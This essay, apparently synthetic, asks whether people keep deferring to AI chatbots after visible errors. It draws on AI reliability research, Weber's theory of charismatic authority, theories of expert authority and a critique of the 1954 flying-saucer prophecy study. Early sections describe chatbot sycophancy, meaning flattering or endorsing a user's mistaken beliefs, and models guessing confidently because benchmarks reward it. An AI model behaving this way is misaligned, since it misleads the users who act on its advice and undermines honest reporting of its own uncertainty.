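# Deference to a trusted AI advisor after it errs, and what studies of prophets and founders can predict

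## What it means to keep deferring to an AI advisor

An AI advisor is an AI system whose answers or recommendations people seek and then act on. The best known are general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which people ask about matters such as medicines, contracts and family quarrels. To defer to such a system is to adopt its answer because the system gave it, instead of using one's own judgement. All these systems sometimes make errors, and some of the errors become obvious. It is still unclear who keeps deferring after that, and how their habits and beliefs change. Experiments and usage records from 2025 and 2026 provide direct evidence. Older studies of failed prophecies, believers in oracles and movements that lost their founders may also be relevant, since they deal with people who had risked a great deal on a source that turned out to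 be wrong.

### How a chatbot produces advice, and why it can be confidently wrong

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text from patterns in the writing it was trained on. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how developers usually make one. They first train the model on a large body of text, then adjust it, historically mainly with human feedback. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. Developers now also use artificial training data written to fit a stated set of principles, but human feedback is still central. The chatbot composes a plausible answer, which is usually also true, but it doesn't look anything up unless it searches the web or another source.

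In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation begins with the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that rarely appears in its training text. The paper proves that after this stage, a model whose stated probabilities are roughly accurate will produce falsehoods at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays.

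Later training reduces such errors but does not remove them, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of their persistence to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters, too, often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models have fairly accurate internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But users cannot see these signals, and the tone of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is true.

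Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which is one cause of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. When someone seeking advice brings a mistaken belief to a sycophantic chatbot, the chatbot may endorse it, and the person may take that endorsement for a second opinion.

The developer can change or withdraw the model at any time. On October 9, 2026, Google cut the number of models available to free Gemini accounts from three to one, and its help pages gave no reason (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Users who had learned from experience where the withdrawn models were weak had to start learning again.

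### Deference, and when it is warranted

A person defers to an AI advisor when they let its answer take the place of their own judgement. Deference is narrower than use, since a lawyer who asks a chatbot for relevant cases and then reads every one of them is using it without deferring to it. Deference also differs from trust, which is an expectation that the advisor will be right. A parent with a sick child at two in the morning may have little faith in a chatbot and follow its advice anyway because there is no one else to ask. Obedience means doing as one is told because the other party has the power or the right to command, and a soldier can obey an order while still judging it to be stupid.

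Deference to an AI can resemble obedience, even when the AI has no power over users except what they give it. Among 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found some in which users called the AI "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Such extremes are rare. The most common severe problem in the study, the potential for a conversation to badly distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of this or related harms received more approval than average, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that deferring helped them.

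Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deference is not a fault in itself, and give the example of children who defer to their parents. Adults defer to pharmacists and electricians all the time, and would be worse off if they didn't. Deference is warranted when it matches how reliable the advisor is on the kind of question asked. A person can get this wrong by following a poor advisor too readily or by ignoring a good one.

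Continuing to consult an advisor after an error can be reasonable. Suppose a person working alone gets 70 out of 100 questions of some kind right, and the advisor gets 90. Someone who always follows the advisor will make 10 mistakes per 100 questions, while someone who drops it after its first mistake will go back to making 30. How much a single error should lower trust depends on the length and quality of the advisor's record, but after a long, good record it should often lower trust only slightly. The calculation changes if a single mistake could kill someone, or if a quick check would have caught it.

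The hard part of the definition is "the kind of question asked", because a general reputation doesn't show where an advisor errs. Artificial Analysis' comparison page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gave that model 65 on a broad index of capability in November 2026, first among 74 models and above the median of 40 for comparable ones. In the same month, the research group Epoch AI tried it, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model can lead the field and still fall short on the job a particular person needs done, and that person can't tell this from the ranking alone.

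Deference can also grow through drift, a gradual change in what a group believes, checks or counts as a good reason, which no one decided on. An accounts team that verifies every figure from its AI advisor may, after a year without obvious problems, verify only the figures that look odd. A year later, "the AI gave it" may be enough when somebody asks where a number came from. A manager who weighed the effort of checking and ordered spot checks instead would be responsible for that policy and could defend or reverse it, whereas no one is responsible for drift. Sharma and colleagues argue that something similar happens to individuals, because a person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in situations that the belief has shaped. They could not test this, because they analysed single conversations to protect privacy and so could not follow anyone over time.

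### Scattered users, user communities and institutions

Who is deferring matters a good deal. For example, a patient asks a chatbot whether she can combine two medicines. It says yes, but her pharmacist later says no. She is a scattered user, meaning that she consults the system alone, has told no one that she relies on it, and can drop it without embarrassment. She was also lucky to learn of the error. Without the pharmacist, she might have felt unwell for a week and never connected it with the advice.

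Members of an online forum who all favour one model, by contrast, form a user community, because they share an identity, a meeting place and norms about the AI system. When someone posts a disastrous answer from the model, other members reply, and together they settle what the episode meant. They may decide that the question was badly put, or that the developer has spoiled the latest version. A member who concludes that the model was never much good may have to say so in front of friends. Of the three settings, this is the closest to a religious movement, and if research on prophets and their followers carries over to AI at all, this is the first place to look.

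A benefits office might buy an AI system to recommend which claims to approve, refuse a disabled man his allowance on its advice, and then see him win on appeal. The caseworkers may think the system is mediocre, and some may always have thought so. They still follow it because the procedure requires it, because departing from a recommendation means writing a justification, and because the office has signed a contract and cut the staff who used to do the work by hand. People in an institution can keep deferring to a system after they stop trusting it, because their deference depends on rules and budgets as much as on their opinions. Unlike the patient, the office has an appeals process that alerts it to errors, provided that claimants appeal and someone counts the results.

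One person can be all three in a day. The caseworker may also belong to the forum and ask the chatbot about her own prescriptions in the evening.

### Why the question matters now

The number of people who could defer to an AI advisor has grown very fast. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, up from the 900 million that CTV News gives for late February. Rijo reports that Alphabet said in October the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These figures come from the companies, one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people must be counted in both, so they can't be added together. A large share of the traffic is advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites research on ChatGPT in which most messages asked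 for information or practical guidance, and 30% related to paid work.

The systems have also improved. A more reliable advisor warrants more deference, but it also gives its users less practice at catching mistakes and less reason to keep up the checks that would catch the next one.

In November 2026, a report on the news site Axios started a public quarrel among people who build AI systems over how much authority to hand over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". People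 usually argue for this with the example of self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that no one should be content with a "handover" of society to AI. In Newsweek, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

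Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes handing government to AI, but thinks that letting an AI system drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is in many cases clearly desirable. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

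The two camps are closer on this narrow point than they sound, since nobody in the exchange defended government by AI. The self-driving argument is a good one about when deference is warranted, but it leaves out legitimacy, the question of who is entitled to decide. Amodei himself has said that there will be many cases in which humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. The weakness in his distinction is that deference can grow gradually. A benefits office that automates one task, then the next, and then stops reading the files has partly handed over a piece of government without anyone proposing it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a similar outcome, in which people no longer understand the finance, politics and science they depend on.

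### Three predictions about what follows a visible error

The most natural prediction is that people who have just watched their advisor fail will trust it less. Psychologists have found that people sometimes trust computers less than they rationally should, which they call algorithm aversion, though other experiments have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people tended to rely heavily on a chatbot at first, and to rely on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. If people behave this way outside the laboratory, visible errors largely correct themselves, because people notice them, defer less, and defer more again if the advisor's record improves.

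Research on failed prophecy suggests a rival prediction, that people keep believing by reinterpreting the failure. They find an account, which is an explanation meant to protect the credibility of whoever failed. A prophet's followers might decide that he was right but they misread the date, and a user might decide that the chatbot answered correctly but they typed the wrong question. Much of this research concerns leaders with what the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority, which rests on followers' recognition of extraordinary gifts. It is far from obvious that software can have this kind of authority.

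People may also stop paying attention to an advisor's errors while continuing to defer to it out of habit. Nobody would then defend the advisor, because nobody would be bothered enough to criticize it. Jones and colleagues found that people who learned after each question whether they had got it right followed a consistently wrong chatbot 21% of the time, compared with 48% for people who got no such feedback. But the second group never found out that the chatbot was wrong, so the result shows how easily people miss errors, not whether they ignore errors they have seen.

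What people do and talk about would separate these predictions better than a survey of trust alone, since the benefits office could report very low trust and change nothing. If trust falls, people adopt fewer of the advisor's answers and check more of them. If people reinterpret the failure, they adopt about as many answers as before and talk about the failure a great deal. If they have stopped paying attention, they also adopt about as many, but they talk little about the failure and check the answers less thoroughly.

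## Whether an AI advisor can hold charismatic authority

How well research on prophets can predict how people treat AI advisors depends partly on whether anyone follows an AI as a charismatic leader. Weber (1922) defined authority narrowly in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English version of part of his *Economy and Society*. Someone has authority over a group when its members will probably obey that person's commands, partly because they believe the person has a right to give them. Weber excluded the power a dominant bank has over its rivals and the influence a brilliant debater may have over her friends.

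### Weber's three types

Weber sorted authority into three types by people's reasons for thinking it legitimate. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief or a king because they regard his position and its customs as ancient and sacred. Under legal (or legal-rational) authority, they obey whoever holds an office under valid rules. A tax inspector can demand to see a shopkeeper's accounts but can't give him orders about unrelated matters, because the rules limit the inspector's powers. The introduction to the English edition of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* adds that such officials typically qualify by technical competence, sometimes shown in an examination. Under charismatic authority, people obey a particular person because they trust in that person's revelation, heroism or exemplary character. Weber expected most real cases to mix these types.

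Weber defined charisma as a quality that leads others to treat someone as having supernatural, superhuman "or at least specifically exceptional powers". His examples include prophets, war heroes and people with "a reputation for therapeutic or legal wisdom", and people ask chatbots about both health and law. The powers need not be real. Weber counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a probable case while allowing that he might have been a swindler. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues from a close reading of Weber that charisma is a status that comes more from followers' recognition than from a leader's magnetism. If that is right, software can have charisma without a magnetic personality, as long as its users recognize it as exceptional.

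Followers give this recognition freely, in response to a sign or proof that was originally always a miracle. But in Weber's account, the leader regards it as a duty rather than a favour. Those whom the leader calls must recognise the gift and act accordingly, so a person who ignores the prophet has done wrong.

Weber also predicted that charisma fades, though people often associate it with followers who will put up with anything. If a leader fails for long to prove his powers, and above all if his leadership does not benefit his followers, his authority will probably disappear. Weber's best example is the Chinese emperor, whose subjects took droughts, floods and defeats in war as signs that he lacked the necessary virtue. The emperor then had to do public penance and might have to abdicate. But Weber didn't specify how long "for long" is, so if followers stay after an error, a defender of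 the theory can always say that the leader hasn't failed for long enough yet.

### How an expert's authority differs

People also defer to experts, usually without any devotion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how one could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which McMyler (2014) sets out and criticises in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, is that an authority performs a service. It normally has authority over people if they would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A hiker who wants to get home alive has good reason to turn back when her guide tells her to, because he reads the weather better than she does. She benefits from his skill only if his instruction replaces her own assessment of the clouds. Raz calls a reason that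 replaces one's own assessment in this way pre-emptive.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the same idea to belief. She argues that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. In her view, I am justified in treating someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that their beliefs will survive my later reflection better than beliefs I form by myself.

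A person can sometimes get more answers right by discarding her own reasons than by weighing them alongside an expert's. Take the earlier example of the person who gets 70 out of 100 questions right and the advisor who gets 90, and suppose that the questions are yes-or-no and the two err independently. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the advisor will be right on 27 of those. If the person always follows the advisor, she will get 90 right. If she backs herself in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she will get 80.

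But she may not have to pick at random, because she sometimes knows something the advisor doesn't. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) makes this objection to full replacement and argues that it is especially serious for AI. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their reasons into account, and it shows none of the hesitation that can give away an unsure human expert. Lange would have users treat its output as one weighty reason among their own. He says they should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated area, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence it probably didn't consider, such as a penicillin allergy that a patient never typed in. Otherwise he tells users to defer, so in everyday use his advice will often match Zagzebski's.

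Zagzebski's view also allows for authorities to lose their standing. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, repeats her example of a previously sensible doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating the doctor as an authority. Jäger also reports the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's argument that laypeople can check some things without expertise: whether other authorities disagree, whether the expert has made a mistake in logic, and whether the claim conflicts with what another discipline has established.

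An expert's authority depends on her being better at the kind of question asked, whereas a charismatic leader only needs followers who believe in his gift. Expert authority also creates no loyalty, so a patient can get a second opinion without betraying her doctor, while a disciple who consults a rival prophet may well be betraying his own. Philosophers disagree about whether software can be an expert at all, and *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even a highly accurate AI system cannot have genuine expertise. But whether users treat software as an expert matters more for predicting what they will do.

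### The argument for a charismatic AI advisor

The argument that an AI advisor can be charismatic has three premises: users credit the system with extraordinary ability, they do so because of their experience with it, and they follow its answers for that reason. According to this argument, if all three are true of some group of users, the system has charismatic authority over them, even though it is a computer program.

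For Weber, charismatic authority requires that followers believe a person has exceptional powers, which need not be supernatural, and that they treat the person as a leader because of those powers. Many users would accept that an AI advisor has extraordinary ability, but that meets only the first condition. A pocket calculator is exceptionally good at multiplication, and people don't treat it as a leader. Plenty of people who are amazed by a chatbot still think of it as a tool.

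The claim about experience is less secure. A chatbot's reputation may rest on test scores and its developer's name. Picking a model because it leads a ranking is something like hiring the official with the top exam score, which is closer to legal authority than to charisma. But people also go to faith healers because of what they have heard, and whether they become followers depends on what happens to them there. A user whose chatbot correctly suggests an illness that three doctors missed has had an experience a little like a miracle cure. That experience is also poor evidence of reliability, because she will remember the correct answer for years and may never learn which of the chatbot's other answers were wrong.

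The claim about users' reasons is the hardest to establish, because deference looks much the same from outside whatever causes it. People may follow an advisor because it is usually right, because their employer requires it, because they always have, or because nobody else is available. Weber noted that people sometimes submit out of self-interest, or out of helplessness when they have no acceptable alternative, without believing that whoever they obey is legitimate.

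### Objections, and Gladden's charismatic robots

A charismatic leader has a mission. Weber's prophets demand new obligations of their followers, and the introduction to the English edition calls the charismatic leader "always in some sense a revolutionary". Noema's *The Secret History And Strange Future Of Charisma* adds that Weber thought people turn to such figures in times of crisis, when they have lost faith in institutions. But a general-purpose chatbot answers whatever people ask, and offices buy it to get through ordinary work faster. These differences are a serious objection to calling most use of AI charismatic.

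Developers can, however, write a mission for a chatbot. In *God(bots) and Authority*, Davis, Cotter and colleagues (2025) catalogued religious and spiritual chatbots found through a search engine and two app stores. According to their preliminary findings, developers present these products as assistants, avatars of a religious figure, or angels with access to higher knowledge. An angel has a mission by definition, but the findings concern how developers describe the products, and users may see only an app.

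Weber's definition of charisma does not require sacrifice, which weakens another objection, that a prophet risks prison or poverty while a chatbot gives up nothing. Heroism is one basis for charisma, but revelation or exceptional power is also enough.

A more serious objection is that an AI advisor is not a single public figure. Weber defined charisma as a quality of "an individual personality", but a chatbot conducts millions of separate conversations while its developer replaces the model underneath. Barisione argues in *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber* that Weber's writings also contain a "meta-personal" idea of charisma, which is not tied to one individual. Weber's emperor supports this reading, since he inherited his charisma. Software may therefore meet Weber's definition. In practice, though, a prophet's disciples all hear the same sermon, while chatbot users get different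 answers to similar questions and have no common text to believe in unless they share their conversations.

Gladden (2014), in *The Social Robot as 'Charismatic Leader'*, argued that people would come to obey charismatic robots. He drew on a standard list of the sources of social power, which separates expert power from referent power. People yield to expert power because they think someone has special skills, and to referent power because they admire someone, feel an affinity with them or want their approval. Gladden treated charismatic authority as a form of referent power. He imagined a "Saint-Martyr" robot that people follow for its moral superiority, a "Seducer" that they follow for its romantic allure, and a "Superintelligence", the closest of the three to an AI advisor, that they follow because they find its knowledge intoxicating, whether or not it is useful.

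Gladden expects people to come to obey machines through countless small acts, without ever deciding to, and to notice only afterwards. This is a persuasive account of how obedience could develop gradually, but it has two weaknesses as an argument about charisma. First, most of the evidence comes from fiction, such as the starship Minds of Iain Banks's Culture novels and the robot Maria in *Metropolis*. This shows that people can imagine being devoted to a machine, but not that they will be. Second, obedience that people fail to notice is hard to reconcile with Weber's account of recognition as complete personal devotion, which arises from enthusiasm, or from despair and hope. It is closer to what he called discipline, the prompt and automatic obedience that comes from habit.

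### Four test cases

According to Baril's review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities. McMyler would probably object, since he argues that exercising authority requires a deliberate act, such as telling someone to do something. Whoever is right, a navigation app satisfies all three premises of the argument for charisma. Drivers think it is a better guide to the roads than any person could be, they have learned this from their own journeys, and they follow it for that reason. Yet no one is devoted to it. Drivers get angry when it sends them to a closed bridge, but they still follow its directions afterward.

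The argument applies too broadly because it leaves out Weber's idea that followers have a duty to recognize a charismatic leader. A more useful test would include that duty by asking whether the user feels that ignoring the advisor would be disloyal or merely unwise. Offering the user a more accurate rival would also help distinguish devotees from people who value expertise, who should be glad to switch.

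By this test, most use of a medical chatbot probably involves expert authority. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that a dose is safe and his pharmacist says it isn't. If he treats the chatbot as an expert, he has two conflicting expert opinions, so he will check further and perhaps stop asking it about doses. If he resents the pharmacist for doubting the chatbot, his attitude is closer to a follower's. People have regarded healers in both ways, so the medical subject alone doesn't show which kind of authority is involved.

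Religious questions do not necessarily make people more devoted to a chatbot. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, read posts and comments from 11 Reddit forums, including forums for Muslims, Christians, Hindus and Buddhists. Most of the Muslims and Christians who discussed chatbots as a source of reliable information were sceptical. One warned that chatbots get Islamic rulings wrong and sometimes invent quotations. A Buddhist with no suitable teacher nearby defended using AI to translate a scripture as better than nothing. A Christian who felt that prayers were going unanswered admitted to turning to ChatGPT more than to God, and worried that this was wrong. Huang and colleagues paraphrased the posts, did not say how many made up "most", and warned that people who post on Reddit may not be typical users.

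The Christian's sense of duty suggests that the chatbot did not hold charismatic authority, though the case resembles charisma at first. This person felt guilty about consulting the chatbot, not about neglecting it as a true follower would. People who belong to a religion already feel bound to an authority, which may protect them from devotion to a new one.

The users most likely to have treated an AI as a charismatic authority are those in Sharma and colleagues' sample of conversations who called Claude "Master" or "guru". Some users asked its permission, which seems to imply they accepted that it could refuse. Some may have been joking or playing a role. The users also seem to have been alone with Claude, at least in those conversations. Weber's charismatic leaders have groups of disciples, bound together by emotion, who can encourage each other after a failure, while a solitary follower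 has only the chatbot for encouragement.

### Dependence without belief

In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo and colleagues (2026) propose using power-dependence theory to explain reliance on chatbots, without assuming that users believe in anything. According to this theory, people depend more on a source of something they need when they have fewer alternatives. They cite studies in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said they valued its support more when they had no human to rely on. They suggest that dependence becomes harmful when people find it difficult to stop using a chatbot that is hurting them. They write mainly about emotional support but think the theory could also cover dependence on a chatbot for work.

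They pair this with resource substitution theory, in which a resource benefits people more when they have fewer substitutes for it. That could explain why, in a survey they cite, Black teenagers in the United States were more likely than White teenagers to report using generative AI, particularly for schoolwork. It is unknown whether they also gain more from it. The article's two other theories are mainly about designing better chatbots. Affect control theory, for example, uses people's shared feelings about roles such as "friend" or "teacher" to calculate which responses they would find appropriate.

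Power-dependence theory predicts that people's deference to an advisor after an error depends on their alternatives. Villagers who have no doctor should keep asking a chatbot even after it gives a wrong answer about a rash. If a clinic opens, they should ask it less, even if its answers are as good as ever. Weber's theory predicts instead that charisma wears away under repeated failure, whether or not a clinic opens. The Buddhist who preferred AI to nothing fits power-dependence theory very well.

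How the theory applies to AI depends on what counts as an alternative. Anyone who can open ChatGPT can also open Gemini or Claude, so dependence on any one of them should be low, though dependence on chatbots in general may still be high. After a bad answer, a person with nobody else to ask might put the question to another chatbot. The first chatbot's developer would see a lost customer, even though the person's deference to AI had not fallen. Campos-Castillo and colleagues also leave open how few alternatives a person must have before dependence becomes harmful.

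### Which authority fits which users

In an institution such as the benefits office, the authority is legal and, strictly speaking, belongs to the office rather than the AI system, so an error should change little until someone rewrites the procedure. But if officials justified buying the system by its technical competence, a documented run of errors gives critics a formal reason to demand its removal.

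Scattered users mostly treat an AI advisor as an expert or depend on it because they have nothing better. After it errs, those who treat it as an expert will probably trust it less on that kind of question and about as much as before on others. Those who depend on it will probably keep relying on it.

Traditional authority hardly applies yet, because no AI advisor is old enough for anyone to regard it as sacred.

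Of these settings, only the user community seems likely to give an AI advisor charismatic authority. Its members can agree that the model is special, tell stories of its best answers, and make doubt feel like disloyalty. If they do, they should respond to an error first by looking for an explanation. *Charismatic Machines* (Barisione, 2026) describes credit and blame for AI output as spreading across models, interfaces, users and their social surroundings, so members can easily blame something other than the model. Barisione also calls the symbolic power of generative AI unstable, because people who are impressed by it may also accuse it of bias or deception. Weber's theory implies that members will drift away if the failures continue and they stop benefiting, but it doesn't predict when. A developer may be able to delay this with an apology and a new version, much as an emperor could sometimes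 stay in power after a drought by doing penance.

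## The 1954 flying-saucer study and what its archive shows

The idea that devoted followers will explain away a leader's failure owes much of its popularity to a study of one small group near Chicago. In *When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger, Riecken and Schachter (1956) described how followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife, waited for a flying saucer that never came. The three psychologists reported that committed members kept their faith afterwards and tried harder to convert other people. The book became a classic, and some scholars have used it to explain the rise of early Christianity. But in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025), an independent scholar, used the researchers' own notes to challenge nearly every part of the story.

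### What the book claimed

Martin believed that beings from other planets guided her hand to write messages. In 1954 they told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and that saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at a Michigan university's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former Christian missionaries. Charles lost his job shortly before the predicted flood for pressing Martin's teachings on people too aggressively.

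The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers. Members practised a password for boarding the saucer and removed all the metal from their clothes. On December 20 they gathered at Martin's house, and several times she sent them out into the yard to meet a saucer. Early the next morning, she received a message, later known as the Christmas message, that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned away most reporters now contacted the press themselves.

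Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which he set out in full a year later. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict, and they try to relieve it by changing one or adding a new one. Laughead had sacrificed his job for a flood that didn't happen. He could decide that the prophecy was false, which meant admitting that he had thrown away his career, or he could find a reason why it had been true in some other way. Other people's agreement would make that reason easier to believe, so the theory predicts more recruiting after a failure.

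Festinger and colleagues did not expect this of every disappointed believer. They set five conditions:

1. The person holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what he does.
2. He has committed himself by taking an important step that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it clearly.
4. Disconfirmation, an event that plainly shows the belief to be wrong, occurs, and he recognises it.
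5. He has the support of other believers.

Conviction and commitment make a belief hard to abandon, while clear disconfirmation is a strong reason to abandon it. *When Prophecy Fails* proposes that support from other believers lets people keep the belief, and that an isolated believer will usually give it up.

### Recruiting before the flood

The book's argument depends on a change in behaviour. If the group was already recruiting eagerly, its recruiting after December 21 is weak evidence about the effect of the failure. Festinger and colleagues wrote that the group had made only a brief effort to recruit in August and September, with two press releases and a few talks. Kelly checked this claim against magazines from 1954, a collection of Martin's messages, and a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan.

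The magazines alone seriously undermine the book's account. Charles Laughead sent his warning to more than fifty editors and publishers in August, and the researchers believed that none had printed it. Kelly found it in the September issue of *Roundhouse*, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings, and found a second letter in the October issue. In messages that Martin wrote down in April and May, the aliens tell her to look for followers and spread the news. She also told the Laugheads that the aliens wanted Lillian to send copies of the messages to every saucer club she could reach, and Charles to organise publicity. The researchers knew this, because it comes from the notes of Don Salzman, one of the paid observers.

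Their notes also describe believers recruiting in person. Martin complained that the police were watching her because of her work with high-school students, and said that her job until the flood was to gather new followers. In undated notes, Festinger and Schachter described Charles Laughead and others "pounding" five teenage boys with the news that they were among only 144,000 people who would be saved.

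Some of this evidence is weaker than Kelly suggests. On December 18, Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to a great deal of proselytising. But by then the aliens had already failed to appear once, so Riecken and his co-authors could argue that disconfirmation had begun. Kelly objects that they moved the starting point to suit the theory, and he has a good example. In early December, Martin and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book treats this as an oddity from a quiet period. On December 18 she lectured an air force sergeant for over an hour and a half, and the book presents this as a fine illustration of the new recruiting. The two visits seem very similar. The messages from April and May are even harder for the book's defenders to explain, because they predate even the mass landing that the aliens had promised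 for that summer.

### What the researchers did

Festinger and colleagues admitted that they had probably affected such a small group, but said they had been as passive as they could. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

Riecken became a spiritual authority. Doris Bosted, another observer, described a November meeting where everyone meditated until he arrived. Martin introduced him as "Brother Henry", a title she had given nobody else, and asked whether he had a message for them. In early December he wrote that he could have taken over the movement if he had had any message to bring. He told one member that he belonged to two mystical brotherhoods, which deeply impressed her. Shortly before the flood date, one of Martin's messages named him God's favourite son.

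Riecken's standing mattered on the night the saucers failed to come. He pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt at a new message and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own doubts. In a long speech, Laughead said that he had cut every bridge and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken took this as confirmation of the theory. He went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin then brightened and started writing. She then revealed the Christmas message.

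Kelly concludes that Riecken was responsible for all of it. The order of events supports him, but he overstates one piece of evidence. He writes in his abstract that Riecken later admitted to having "precipitated" the climactic events of the study. In the notes, dated December 20–21, Riecken wrote only that he had precipitated "quite a scene" inside the house. Martin had also tried one new message before Riecken walked out, so she was already looking for an explanation. It is impossible to know whether she would have found one that satisfied the group without him.

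Other observers gave members reasons to believe too. Liz Williams told the Laugheads about an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of Williams and another observer as independent confirmation of her own prophecy. Williams lived so closely with the family that when a psychologist came to check on the children's welfare, Williams told her to stop investigating and speak to her boss, who knew about the study.

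The most damaging discrepancy concerns a box of Martin's private papers. According to notes from January 1955, Riecken told members that he was the "earthly verifier" for the Space Brothers, gained access to the box, put a magical seal on it and gave it to Salzman. In the book, a believer called Mark has the box and does not dare break the seal to retrieve his own documents. The authors present his reluctance as an example of faith surviving disconfirmation. If both versions describe the same box, the discrepancy is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

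### What happened to the belief

Festinger and colleagues wrote that the faith of Martin and the Laugheads remained "firm, unshaken and lasting", and blamed the group's end on outside trouble. Martin had fled Chicago because she faced commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting accusations of insanity and trying to keep custody of their children. Kelly argues that the group dissolved because its members stopped believing.

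Kelly relies mainly on what Martin and the Laugheads said and published later. In 1955, Martin told Gray Barker, the editor of a saucer magazine, that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Charles Laughead suggested to Barker that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Within two years, Martin was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra, and Kelly found no defence of the flood prediction or the Christmas message in 24 volumes of her teachings. He found no formal recantation by the Laugheads, but also no sign that they promoted either idea again. In February 1955, Lillian Laughead wrote about alien footprints for *Mystic Magazine* instead of the Christmas message, although its readers were an ideal audience for that message.

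Kelly says that Martin recanted immediately, but this overstates how quickly and how fully she gave up the prophecy. After Christmas, while in hiding, she still insisted that aliens had mingled with the crowd outside her home on Christmas Eve. She told Barker that she had never taken the rescue literally, which is hard to believe because she had kept sending people into the yard to meet it. This claim allowed her to give up the prediction without admitting an error, which protected her credibility.

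The evidence against a lasting wave of recruiting is stronger. Marsh Ray, an observer who first visited on Christmas Day, found no leadership and no recruitment, only people looking for a sign. Kelly also offers an ordinary explanation for members' sudden interest in the press. Before the prophecy failed, they were busy preparing to leave the planet and had little time for hostile reporters, and afterwards they wanted to answer the mockery.

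Many members had never been firm believers. Festinger and colleagues counted only 8 of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, as heavily committed. They also described a new follower who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back. Yet a year later Festinger wrote about a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

### Replies to Kelly

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was too narrow. He wanted more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. All three later studied alien messages together in Latin America. In May 1955 the Laugheads also waited for another saucer, this time on the word of a rival psychic.

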